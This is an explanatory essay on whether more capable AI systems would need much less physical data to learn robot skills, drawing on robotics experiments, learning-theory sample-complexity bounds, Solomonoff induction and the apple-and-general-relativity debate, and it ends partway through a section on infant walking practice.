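# Whether smarter learners need far less physical data

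## The question and the argument behind it

Robots learn most manual skills from recorded examples, which take time and money to make. People disagree about whether a much more intelligent AI system would need fewer examples. Some who expect AI to become more capable rapidly think such a system could master physical work from a little real-world experience, as people seem to do. Others think that learning to control a body and handle objects will still require large amounts of physical data, however capable the learner is.

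An experiment with human beginners illustrates the gap. *Mobile ALOHA* (2024) presents a mobile two-armed robot that a person controls directly, which roboticists call teleoperation. Eight computer science students who had never used the robot each spent three minutes handling objects with it. An expert then demonstrated a task, and each student tried it five times. Their average time fell from 46 seconds to 28 for wiping up wine and from 75 seconds to 36 for a task with a cabinet, close to the expert's speed.

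Getting a robot to do such a task with nobody at the controls usually takes much more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that somebody teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks, quotes Holson's estimate that each recording lasts ten to thirty seconds, so one task takes between half an hour and several hours of robot time. A student in the wine test had six or seven minutes, including the free play.

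The comparison is rough, but the robot's arms were no better when a student controlled them, so clumsy hardware cannot be the whole explanation. The students, though, were between 21 and 26 and had been wiping tables and opening cabinets since childhood. Their human senses also helped. In *Flash ALOHA* (2026), seven volunteers with little or no teleoperation experience practised fitting a battery into a remote control. They worked up to three times as fast when they sat close and moved the robot's actual arms, feeling the contact, as when they controlled the robot by puppeteering.

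How fast AI might spread from computers into physical work depends partly on how much less data a better learner would need. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers what would follow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software with little new hardware. A sceptic can object that, with today's methods, each job would take millions of recorded attempts, which would take years or decades to collect. If the new systems learned from about as much experience as a person does, collecting it would take only months. A thousand people per job, recording their screens and wearing head cameras, would supply 300 years of experience in four months.

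Robotics faces obstacles besides data. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes most accounts of an intelligence explosion for promising fast progress in robotics without specifying what the AI would have to solve, and it also points to hardware. An average man can lift about 20 kg in each hand, while one of the most advanced five-fingered robot hands carries 4 kg. Learning faster does not make a hand stronger, so even if the optimists are right about data, the hardware problem would remain.

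### How a robot learns a task

Physical data means records of real bodies acting on real objects. It can come from robots, people wearing sensors, or video of people at work.

A robot learns a policy from such records. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described the company's version to Brian Heater (2026) in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*. It takes in camera images and outputs a list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled. For a simpler robot, the unused places in the list are zeros.

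A demonstration is a recorded performance of a task that the learner uses as an example. The simplest way to use a few hundred demonstrations is to train a network to imitate them, with no other training. Much recent work starts with pretraining, which is training on a large and broad dataset before anyone has picked the task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on data from the particular task and changes the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Levine explained to Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that Physical Intelligence starts from a model already pretrained on images and text and adds a part that produces movements. The pretrained model can identify objects and tell roughly where they are in a picture, but it has never moved anything.

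In-context learning changes a model's behaviour by putting an example in its input, without changing its weights. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from the robotics company Generalist, reports tests of both this method and weight adjustment on short, simple handling tasks. Ten rounds of weight adjustment on five minutes of data per task, about 50 demonstrations, gave an average success rate of 83%. In-context learning, with three to twelve seconds of demonstration in the input, gave 59%.

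### Which data to count

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance on a stated task. This can be measured in total or marginal data. Total data is everything the learner has ever used, including whatever data formed its prior (what it knew or assumed before seeing the task). Marginal data is the additional data it needs for one new task, given what it already knows.

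Which of two learners needs less data can depend on whether pretraining data is counted. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of recorded physical interaction, none of it from robots, and then given about one hour of robot data for each new task. Suppose that a rival network trained from scratch needs 200 hours of robot data (an invented figure) to do one of those tasks equally well. The rival needs 200 times as much marginal data as Generalist's model, but Generalist's model has used about 2,500 times as much data in total, 500,001 hours compared with 200.

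Which learner needs less total data also depends on the number of tasks. For *n* tasks, GEN-1 needs 500,000 + *n* hours, and the rival, which starts from scratch on each task, needs 200*n*. The two totals are equal at a little over 2,500 tasks. The rival needs less data below that number, and GEN-1 needs less above it. Someone who wants one robot for one job and someone who wants to automate an economy could therefore reasonably disagree about which learner is more efficient.

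A network with no pretraining may never match a pretrained one. Generalist's average success rates on GEN-1's tasks, as given by The Robot Report, were 19% for networks trained from scratch, 64% for the company's earlier GEN-0 model after fine-tuning, and 99% for GEN-1.

The level of performance matters as much as the amount of data. In his conversation with Heater, Levine gives the example of a robot that makes a decent peanut butter sandwich nine times out of ten and drops the tenth on the floor. It then has to clean up, perhaps with a mop, which it didn't learn to do by making the first nine. A robot that needs little data to reach 90% success may therefore still need a lot to reach 99.9%. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* provides some evidence of this. More pretraining improved results even with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data,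 but the best success rates, up to 99% in certain cases, came from combining heavy pretraining with ample data from the task itself.

### Chollet's definition, and a circle to avoid

The claim that smarter learners need less data can easily become true by definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in unlimited knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. By this definition, if two systems with similar prior knowledge get the same amount of practice at tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

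The formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During training the "intelligent system" generates a "skill program", the program responds to a situation, and the system receives a score and some feedback and updates itself. At evaluation the learner drops out, and the last skill program faces new situations alone. In robot terms the skill program is the policy, and the intelligent system is the training method together with whatever it starts from. Chollet then measures generalisation difficulty with a ratio:

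GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, and S is the shortest that performs well enough at evaluation. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. The difficulty is the ratio H(S | T) / H(S), which runs from 0 to 1. For example, a robot that practised lifting a mug from one fixed spot could have performed perfectly in training by blindly replaying a single movement. If the mug stays in that spot at evaluation, the difficulty is zero because the replay is still good enough. If the mug can stand anywhere, the difficulty is close to one because the replay is nearly useless.

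Chollet did not present this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Patel also offers sample efficiency as "one definition of intelligence" in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

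If "more intelligent" means needing less data, the thesis is true by definition, and no experiment with a robot could show otherwise. A reader's comment beneath the article in Inference Magazine comes close to this position. The commenter observes that people can use an arbitrary teleoperated robot after hours of practice, and concludes that if AIs cannot do substantially better, there has been no "true intelligence explosion". That may be a fair use of the words, but it gives no reason to expect that the systems AI companies build will be intelligent in that sense.

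Chollet defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, so whether the thesis is a tautology depends on the scope. He compares intelligence to the human body, which is versatile on Earth but unfit for the surface of Venus. He also sets aside low-level sensorimotor priors, such as an infant's grasping reflex, because they matter only to someone building an artificial body on the human plan. Many robotics companies are trying to build something very similar. If the scope includes physical tasks, the thesis is a tautology. If it covers only digital tasks, the thesis is a factual claim that could be false, namely that learning digital tasks efficiently leads to learning physical tasks efficiently, even though the two sets are quite different.

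A test therefore needs a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on how much data a learner needs or include physical learning. One option is success at work done on computers. Forethought uses a measure of this kind, the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects that AI at that point will still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill, but will compensate with greater numbers, speed and knowledge. If that is right, a system can score very high on this measure and still have poor sample efficiency, so the relation between the two has to be tested rather than assumed.

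### The argument in four premises

With that separate measure in hand, the argument for the thesis goes like this.

1. Humans and animals learn physical skills from far less physical experience than robots do.
2. The difference lies in the learner, not in a hidden stock of data.
3. Gains in general ability, won mostly on digital data, carry over to physical learning.
4. What a learner must still measure about bodies and objects is small.

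So a much more intelligent system would need little physical data to master a new skill.

The comparison with living things serves as a proof of possibility. If it failed, the argument would lose its best example but would not be refuted, since a machine might still outdo every animal. The comparison also depends heavily on the measure used. The students with the two-armed robot do very well on marginal data, but their total data includes more than two decades of handling things.

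Those decades may account for the hidden stock of data, and so may evolution. If the students learned quickly because of childhood practice rather than a better way of learning, a machine would first need some equivalent of that childhood. It might need it only once, though, because engineers can copy a trained network to any number of robots. Robots would then require one very large collection of data, followed by a small one for each new task. That is more data than the thesis promises, but far less than a full collection for every task.

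Moravec's paradox complicates the step from digital ability to physical learning: what people find easy is hard for AI, and often the reverse, so machines' physical skill has so far lagged behind their intellectual skill. Physical Intelligence points out that language models can solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. Holson had proposed a set of everyday challenges for robots, including putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, and expected some to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence soon managed almost all of them using cameras alone. Levine told Heater that the researchers had done nothing special, and credited the people who collected a little extra specialised data. This counts against pessimism about robots, but it is weaker support for the thesis, because the robots still needed more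 physical data, though not much. Optimists can reply that nobody has yet tried the experiment with a system far more capable than today's. Inference Magazine sees a practical difficulty in building one, because a company can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer but needs expensive real-world trials to test a better robot learner.

The last premise concerns residual uncertainty, meaning what a learner with an excellent prior still does not know about a particular lid or the slack in a particular gripper. Somebody has to measure these details, or the robot has to discover them by touch. If a few seconds of contact are enough, the premise holds. If precise work depends on many such details, and they differ between objects and between robot bodies, then every new job requires new data, and intelligence reduces that need only up to a point.

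### Who holds which view

Forethought accepts the conclusion and expects AI after a software intelligence explosion to match or beat human sample efficiency on real-world tasks, arguing that learning algorithms carry over to new domains even where trained networks do not. It guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *That Alien Message* (Read the Sequences) that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He imagines a superintelligence that is already considering general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple.

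On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel emphasizes the current gap between human and robot learning. A person can learn to teleoperate a robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and leaves open whether automated AI researchers could fix this.

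Brooks doesn't expect systems that learn from video to become dexterous, because video leaves out touch, and thinks the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Levine also expects physical skill to remain limited by data, but is much more optimistic. Levine told Patel in 2025 that robotics probably needs as much experience as language did, but conceded that nobody knows. Levine thinks simulation and video help most when added to a large base of real-world data. Levine also thinks companies can collect that base, likening the effort to building a house or a bridge, and gave a median estimate of five years for robots that run a household on their own. Someone can therefore reject the thesis that smarter learners need far less physical data and still expect capable robots soon.

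## The least data any learner needs

The argument's fourth premise is that a learner with a good prior has little left to measure about a particular body or object. Part of this can be tested with mathematical results from learning theory on sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Some of these results are lower limits that apply to every learning method, however much computing power it uses, so they would apply to a superintelligence too.

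### Counting the possible rules

The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose that a robot must learn to predict from a camera image whether a grasp will hold. It receives *m* examples, each an image with the correct answer, and chooses a rule from a fixed set H, the hypothesis class. |H| is the number of rules in that set. The chosen rule may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future grasps. An unlucky set of examples can mislead any learner, so the method may also fail to find such a rule with probability up to δ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show that the following number of examples is enough, provided that some rule in H is always right and that the examples are a random sample of the grasps the robot will face later:

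m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A rule that is wrong more than ε of the time gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and gets *m* in a row right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula. With that many examples, the learner can choose any rule that fits them all.

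With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the robot should judge 99% of grasps correctly, and the method should work 95% of the time. For a class of 2^1000 rules, the most that 1,000-bit descriptions can distinguish, the formula gives about 69,600 examples. If a prior narrows the class to 2^20 rules, roughly a million, the number falls to about 1,690. Each halving of the class saves about 69 examples. All of the saving comes from what the learner knew beforehand, and it is real only if the smaller class still contains the right rule.

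Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of examples each learner needs by ten, so even the learner with the good prior needs about 16,900.

These numbers are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer examples. Suppose every rule in the class has the form "the grasp holds if the force exceeds a certain cut-off", with 2^1000 possible cut-offs. About 300 random examples are then enough for 1% error, because the rules differ only in their cut-off, and a few examples near the true one are enough to predict the result of almost every other grasp.

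A better measure of the size of a class is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. The cut-off rules have a VC dimension of one, since no such rule predicts that a weak grip will hold and a stronger one will slip. A class of 2^1000 rules can have a VC dimension of up to 1,000, and a class of 2^20 rules one of up to 20. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the known lower bound for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100:

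m ≥ max{ (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) }

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a bound of the same form, without explicit constants, for any δ below 1/2, including the 5% used above. With ε and δ both at 0.01, every learner needs at least 3,100 examples if *d* is 1,000, and at least 460 if *d* is 20. Hanneke's method, which trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote, comes within a constant factor of the lower bound. In the worst case, a cleverer algorithm could therefore improve on it by at most a constant factor.

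The lower bound describes the worst case, with the hardest rule in the class and the hardest mix of situations, and a real task may be much easier. Research on neural scaling laws measures how quickly the error of actual networks falls with more data. A robot can also do worse than the theory predicts, because its own mistakes take it into situations that its examples did not include.

The class may also contain no correct rule, for instance because every rule in it ignores a sticky patch on the gripper. The learner can then hope only to come within ε of the best rule in the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical guarantee in this case takes on the order of d/ε² examples instead of d/ε, which is a hundred times as many at 1% error.

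The penalty for having no perfect rule is often smaller. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), the number of examples needed grows with (ν + ε)/ε², where ν is the error rate of the best available rule and ε is how far above that rate the learner may end up. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, coming within one percentage point of it takes about 11 times as many examples as when a perfect rule exists. Ben-David and colleagues studied cases in which each input always has the same right answer and any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs. A learner that memorises some of its examples then needs on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, so a learner with a somewhat wrong model of the world can still be sample-efficient.

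### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine the idea of a generally better learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. Under the first, every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. Under the second, every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly.

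The first theorem applies to a robot that has tried three grasps and must predict whether a fourth will hold. Whatever happened in the first three, exactly two sets of four outcomes match those results, one in which the fourth grasp holds and one in which it slips. If all sets of outcomes are equally likely, the first three grasps carry no information about the fourth, and even a superintelligence can predict it no better than chance.

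That equal weighting describes a world with almost no patterns. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Among random strings of bits, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far more than that. The researchers also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained computer-vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and its larger versions did so more strongly.

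The theorems therefore allow one learner to be better than another on most problems people care about, but only if its assumptions fit the world, since a learner with no assumptions has nothing to generalise from. They don't settle whether a preference for simplicity, or a prior formed from text and images, fits the behaviour of rubber, cloth and grease closely enough to save much physical data.

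### What reasoning cannot remove

Even a learner that knows the correct physical law may have to measure the numbers in it. Suppose a robot needs the coefficient of friction between its fingertips and a particular cup. Each test gives the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging *n* independent tests reduces the typical error to σ/√n. If ε now means the error allowed in the coefficient, the robot needs about (σ/ε)² tests. With σ = 0.05, it needs 25 tests for an error of 0.01 and 2,500 for an error of 0.001.

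If the errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the average contains all the information the readings hold about the coefficient, so thinking harder about the same readings would not help. With other kinds of error, a clever method can do better than the average, for example by discarding the occasional wild reading. Checking a robot's reliability takes many trials for much the same reason. Hoeffding's inequality, which is included in lecture notes by Bloch, limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value. By that inequality, about 18,400 trials are enough to estimate a success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is.

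A good prior reduces the number of tests by a fixed amount, so the proportional saving shrinks as the required accuracy rises. Suppose that experience with similar cups already gives the coefficient to within about τ, again with normally distributed errors. That experience replaces (σ/τ)² tests, or about six if τ is 0.02. The robot then needs no tests for an accuracy of 0.02, 19 instead of 25 for an accuracy of 0.01, and 2,494 instead of 2,500 for an accuracy of 0.001.

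Reasoning can sometimes make a precise measurement unnecessary. A robot that grips a mug with twice the force probably needed does not have to know the friction to two decimal places. This is harder with a ripe tomato, because the force needed to hold it may be close to the force that crushes it.

Apparent noise can also turn out to be a pattern. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, analysed an experiment in which a robot tried to push a block the same way 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. The block's paths spread out widely, and on some surfaces they formed separate clusters. They traced most of the spread to friction that differed by direction. The robot dragged the block back after each push and left it at a slightly different angle, so the next push met different friction. Once they allowed for the starting angle, the result of a push was nearly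 predictable.

A better model removed most of the apparent randomness, which favours the optimists. But Ma and Rodriguez had to fit a separate curve for each surface, using pushes on that surface. Two of the plastics also seem to have worn down during the experiment, so their friction changed as the robot was measuring it. The formula (σ/ε)² holds only if the friction coefficient is constant. When it drifts, old readings become outdated, and averaging more of them stops helping.

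A robot's sensors set a further limit. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate an upper limit on the average performance any controller could achieve with a given sensor, based on how much the sensor reveals about what matters for the task. Their examples include a robot catching a falling object and another avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. A more intelligent controller can get closer to this limit, but raising it requires a better sensor or a better view.

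### What a good choice of measurements can remove

So far the examples have arrived at random. In active learning, the learner chooses its own examples and sometimes needs far fewer.

Suppose a robot needs to find the smallest grip force that keeps a cup from slipping, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries forces at random, it can use the lowest force that held as its estimate. This is accurate enough only if at least one try landed within 0.001 above the smallest force that works. Each try has a 0.999 probability of missing that band, so it takes about 3,000 tries to reduce the chance that all of them miss to 5%. If the robot instead always tries the middle of the remaining range, it halves the range each time, and ten tries divide it by 1,024, which is enough.

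This still works with moderate noise. If each try gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the robot can repeat each test seven times and take the majority result, which finds the threshold in 70 tries with better than 95% confidence. The saving shrinks if the outcome becomes more random close to the threshold, as it may with a real cup. Measuring friction also still takes (σ/ε)² tests, however well the robot chooses them, because even the most informative measurement has errors that must be averaged out.

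*Activized Learning* (2011) describes a problem as learnable "at an exponential rate" if the number of labels grows only with a power of log(1/ε), as it does for the threshold. The size of the gain varies with the problem. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, obtained exponential savings without assuming low noise, by letting the learner decline to answer uncertain cases for a small penalty. This might suit a robot that can call for help, though somebody then has to handle the cases it declines.

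There is also a minimum amount of data that any learner needs. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half the remaining possibilities, so identifying one of 2^1000 rules takes 1,000 answers, and identifying one of 2^20 takes 20. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for learners that only need to be approximately right. Even if they can ask about cases of their own choosing, they need at least (d − 1)/9 examples and questions, where *d* is again the VC dimension. For a dimension of 1,000, this minimum is 111, which is far below 69,600, but it still grows in proportion to the complexity of the class.

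Choosing which cases to test helps least when the unknown fact could be anywhere. For example, a robot might be checking a gear with 60 teeth, at most one of which is chipped, by testing one tooth at a time. A test that finds no chip rules out only that tooth, so in the worst case the robot has to test all 60, whatever order it uses. The VC dimension of this problem is only one, but its difficulty is captured by another quantity, the star number. This is the size of the largest set of cases for which some rule can be changed on any one case while keeping its answers on the others. For this gear it is 60. In noise-free problems, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* finds a clear advantage for active learning when the star number is much smaller than d/ε, the VC dimension divided by the allowed error rate. A photograph of the whole gear would solve the robot's problem, but the robot would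 need a better instrument, or would need to think of using one.

The examples still give the optimists a strong argument. A robot that collects random demonstrations may need 300 times as many trials as one that chooses its next trial well, and robots that choose their own experiments can use this advantage. Real trials are harder to run than queries in a theorem, though, because the cup may break or someone may have to put it back.

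### When small errors grow

In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting position grow exponentially. Suppose the error in predicting a tumbling die doubles every tenth of a second (an invented rate). A robot that knows the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre will be wrong by about ten centimetres after one second. To predict two seconds ahead equally well, it must know the starting position a thousand times more accurately. If it gets that accuracy by averaging, it needs a million times as many measurements. Perfect knowledge of mechanics does not change this, because the robot lacks information about where the die is.

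Most handling does not require such predictions, because a robot can look again after a few hundredths of a second and correct its movement before the error has grown much. Much of the contact involved is also less chaotic than it looks. In the pushing experiment that Ma and Rodriguez analysed, paths from different starting angles seldom crossed, and the same starting angle led to much the same result even after hundreds of pushes. Chaos makes it hard to plan a long sequence of bounces in advance, but it is a weak reason to doubt that a robot can learn tasks such as folding shirts.

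### When the prior is wrong

A strong prior saves data only if it is right. In the earlier friction test, with σ at 0.05, the robot might start with a prior that puts the coefficient at 0.60 with a spread of 0.005. That prior carries as much weight as 100 tests. If an oily film has lowered the true coefficient to 0.40 and the robot combines its prior with new readings by the usual formula, it needs 1,900 tests to bring its estimate within 0.01 of the truth, compared with 25 if it had no prior.

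A sensible learner would be less rigid and allow some chance of an oily film. After ten readings averaging around 0.40, a value of 0.60 would be very improbable, so the learner would switch to the oily film as the explanation. It needs to give the surprising possibility at least a little probability, because no amount of data will help if it gives the truth a probability of exactly zero.

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is designed to avoid that mistake. It considers every process that a computer program could describe. Each process μ receives an initial weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler processes start with more weight and none starts with zero. The method then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and predicts by averaging over all the processes.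 *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states Solomonoff's error bound:

total expected squared error < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant

The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability and the true one, and the total covers an unlimited future. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 693 plus the constant. The 693 equals ln|H| for a class of 2^1000 rules, so here too each additional bit of complexity raises the bound by a fixed amount. The bound doesn't specify when the errors occur, and a process that changes its behaviour after three years can produce some of them then.

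Past experience reduces what is left to learn. The *Treatise* gives a similar bound on future errors, in which the main term is K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program for the process when the program can also use the observations so far, x. This term is a formal counterpart of residual uncertainty. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* develops bounds of this kind. For example, a process might repeat forever a picture that takes a million bits to describe. A learner may make something like a million errors before it has seen the whole picture, but should make hardly any after that.

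Nobody can build this ideal predictor, because it is uncomputable. An exact prediction would require running every possible program, including programs that never finish, and no general method can tell which ones those are. A computer can get closer and closer to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close it has come.

Real systems can only approximate the ideal predictor, and this can add a lot of error when the true process is one the prior considered unlikely. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor whose loss, averaged over everything the prior expects, exceeds the ideal's by a small amount η. If the prior gives the true process a weight *w*, the ideal predictor's total error is on the order of log(1/w), and the approximate one can have an additional error on the order of η/w. With a weight of one in a million and an η of 0.01, log(1/w) is about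 20 and η/w is about 10,000.

That is the worst case, and the proof uses a predictor built to fail in the rare situation being tested. Averaged over processes drawn from the prior, the extra error is only on the order of η. A model can therefore look almost ideal on a broad benchmark and still do badly in some uncommon setting. Li and Teng see this as a reason to fine-tune and to generate extra data on rare but important kinds of task. If detailed physical contact is rare in a model's training data, their result is a reason to collect more data on it, even if the model predicts almost everything else well.

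### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a story from 2008, draws on Solomonoff's ideal. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, sending one bit per second. After about a month and a half, humanity has received about four million bits, which form a kind of picture. A new picture arrives every ten years. From the first few, physicists infer that the senders' universe has five dimensions and work out how objects move there. Humanity eventually understands the senders well enough to outwit them. For the slow-moving senders, the whole exchange takes hours or days.

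Yudkowsky uses the story to support his claim that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He allows that it might not be the leading hypothesis by then, but thinks one frame showing a bent blade of grass might be enough to suggest it. He accepts that there is a limit to what data can reveal, since one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but he thinks the limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

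In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the claim in detail. Titotal took it to mean that Newton's theory of gravity would be near the top of the AI's list of hypotheses after three frames, and that general relativity would be reasonably likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's words could also be read more weakly, as saying only that general relativity would be somewhere on the list. That is true, but it would be true without any frames, because Solomonoff's predictor gives general relativity some weight before it has seen any data.

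The early steps of the inference are plausible. Titotal grants that two frames of a slightly rotating apple might reveal a solid, three-dimensional object, because the patterns near its centre shift more than those at its edge. A third frame could suggest acceleration but could not show that it is constant, since some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. At 30 frames per second, with the apple's position known to half a millimetre, the estimated acceleration would have an error of about 11%, and the AI would have to know the apple's size to convert pixels into metres.

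More frames improve the estimate, but titotal points out that they soon add little, because the twenty-first frame shows mostly what the first twenty did. Yudkowsky includes this point in his own account of the limit, noting that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version.

It is harder to get from "things accelerate downwards" to "masses attract each other". Two apples falling side by side show no sign of attracting each other. Titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. (Titotal understates the resulting acceleration by a factor of about ten, but even with the correct figure the apples would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds.) To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the AI would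 have to suppose that an object outside the frame is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything inside it. A constant downward push, or a camera in an accelerating spaceship, would explain the same frames more simply.

Even very careful analysis of the pixels could not tell these theories apart. Newton's theory implies that gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the ground. Over a one-metre fall, this changes the apple's position by less than a micrometre, far too little for a webcam to register. Einstein's corrections are smaller still, roughly one part in a billion. When two theories predict the same pixels, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

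Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that a real photograph contains much more than an apple. Its millions of bits include shadows, reflections and the structure of plants, while the basic laws of physics might take only a few thousand bits to write down. A mind with unlimited computing power could perhaps pick out those laws from the picture. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the AI would work by taking measurements, as a physics student would. But the bits help only to the extent that they depend on the law in question, and titotal has a good test of that. The apple and the grass in the post's pictures were both computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

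The bent grass presents a similar problem. How far a blade bends depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, and one picture can't separate the two. Titotal adds that the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant that a webcam can't capture. Physicists overcame such problems by building experiments that isolate one variable. Henry Cavendish, for example, measured the attraction between two balls using a 160 kg ball and a delicate twisting balance, both shielded from draughts. Titotal thinks an AI could have discovered the laws of physics from the same evidence much faster than people did, but not without the experiments.

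The strong version of the apple claim is wrong because the frames do not contain the evidence needed to support it. Yudkowsky is still right on the broader point that people extract much less from their observations than an ideal reasoner could, and titotal does not show that human scientists are near the limit.

### A law of physics and a particular gearbox

The apple example is in one way irrelevant to robotics. A future AI will not need to discover gravity from a video, because Newton's and Einstein's equations are in its training data. General laws suit a prior especially well because they are short, apply to every object, and can be copied from one learner to another.

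The laws of mechanics don't determine the slack in a particular gearbox, which depends on how a machine cut the metal and how people have used the gearbox since. Suppose the gearbox has 60 teeth and a robot needs to know the slack at each tooth to one of 256 levels. That is 480 bits of information. Knowledge of how factories make gearboxes and how gears wear can reduce the remaining uncertainty to perhaps 200 bits, but not to zero, because gearboxes from the same production line differ in ways that no book records.

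The number of unknown bits doesn't reliably predict how hard they are to find. A robot could record the slack at every tooth of the gearbox in perhaps a minute by turning it slowly in both directions while measuring the angle at each end. A sheet of cloth has vastly more possible arrangements than the gearbox, but one camera image shows most of its current arrangement. The image doesn't show how the layers lie underneath, how stiff the fabric is or how easily it slides. A gentle tug may reveal enough of this to fold a towel, because folding doesn't require knowing the stiffness precisely.

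A smarter learner can work out which unknowns matter and which movement would reveal them. That could save a robot thousands of trials on a towel, but the robot could still need many measurements on a precision gearbox, where the readings are noisy and the tolerance is tight. If the slack in the gears also changes as the gearbox warms up, the robot has to measure it again, however well it understands gears.

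## What human and animal motor learning shows

Learning theory sets minimum amounts of data, but it doesn't show that a real learner can get close to those minimums. People and animals are the best evidence that one can. The argument's first two premises are that people and animals need far less physical experience than robots do, and that better learning is the reason.

### The practice behind a child's walk

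Infants practise walking a great deal. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded 12- to 19-month-olds during free play, and the infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. New walkers fall more, with 1,456 steps and 32 falls per hour reported by Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014) in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*.

The number of steps and falls before a child walks well depends on how long the child practices each day and on what counts as walking well. At the average rates, an article in The Psychologist estimates about 14,000 steps and 100 falls in a day with six active hours. According to *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters*, balance improves for up to six months after the first independent steps, and a second phase of finer adjustment continues until about age seven. Six months of such days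 comes to about 2.6 million steps and 18,000 falls at the average rates, or 1.6 million steps and 35,000 falls at the beginners' rates.

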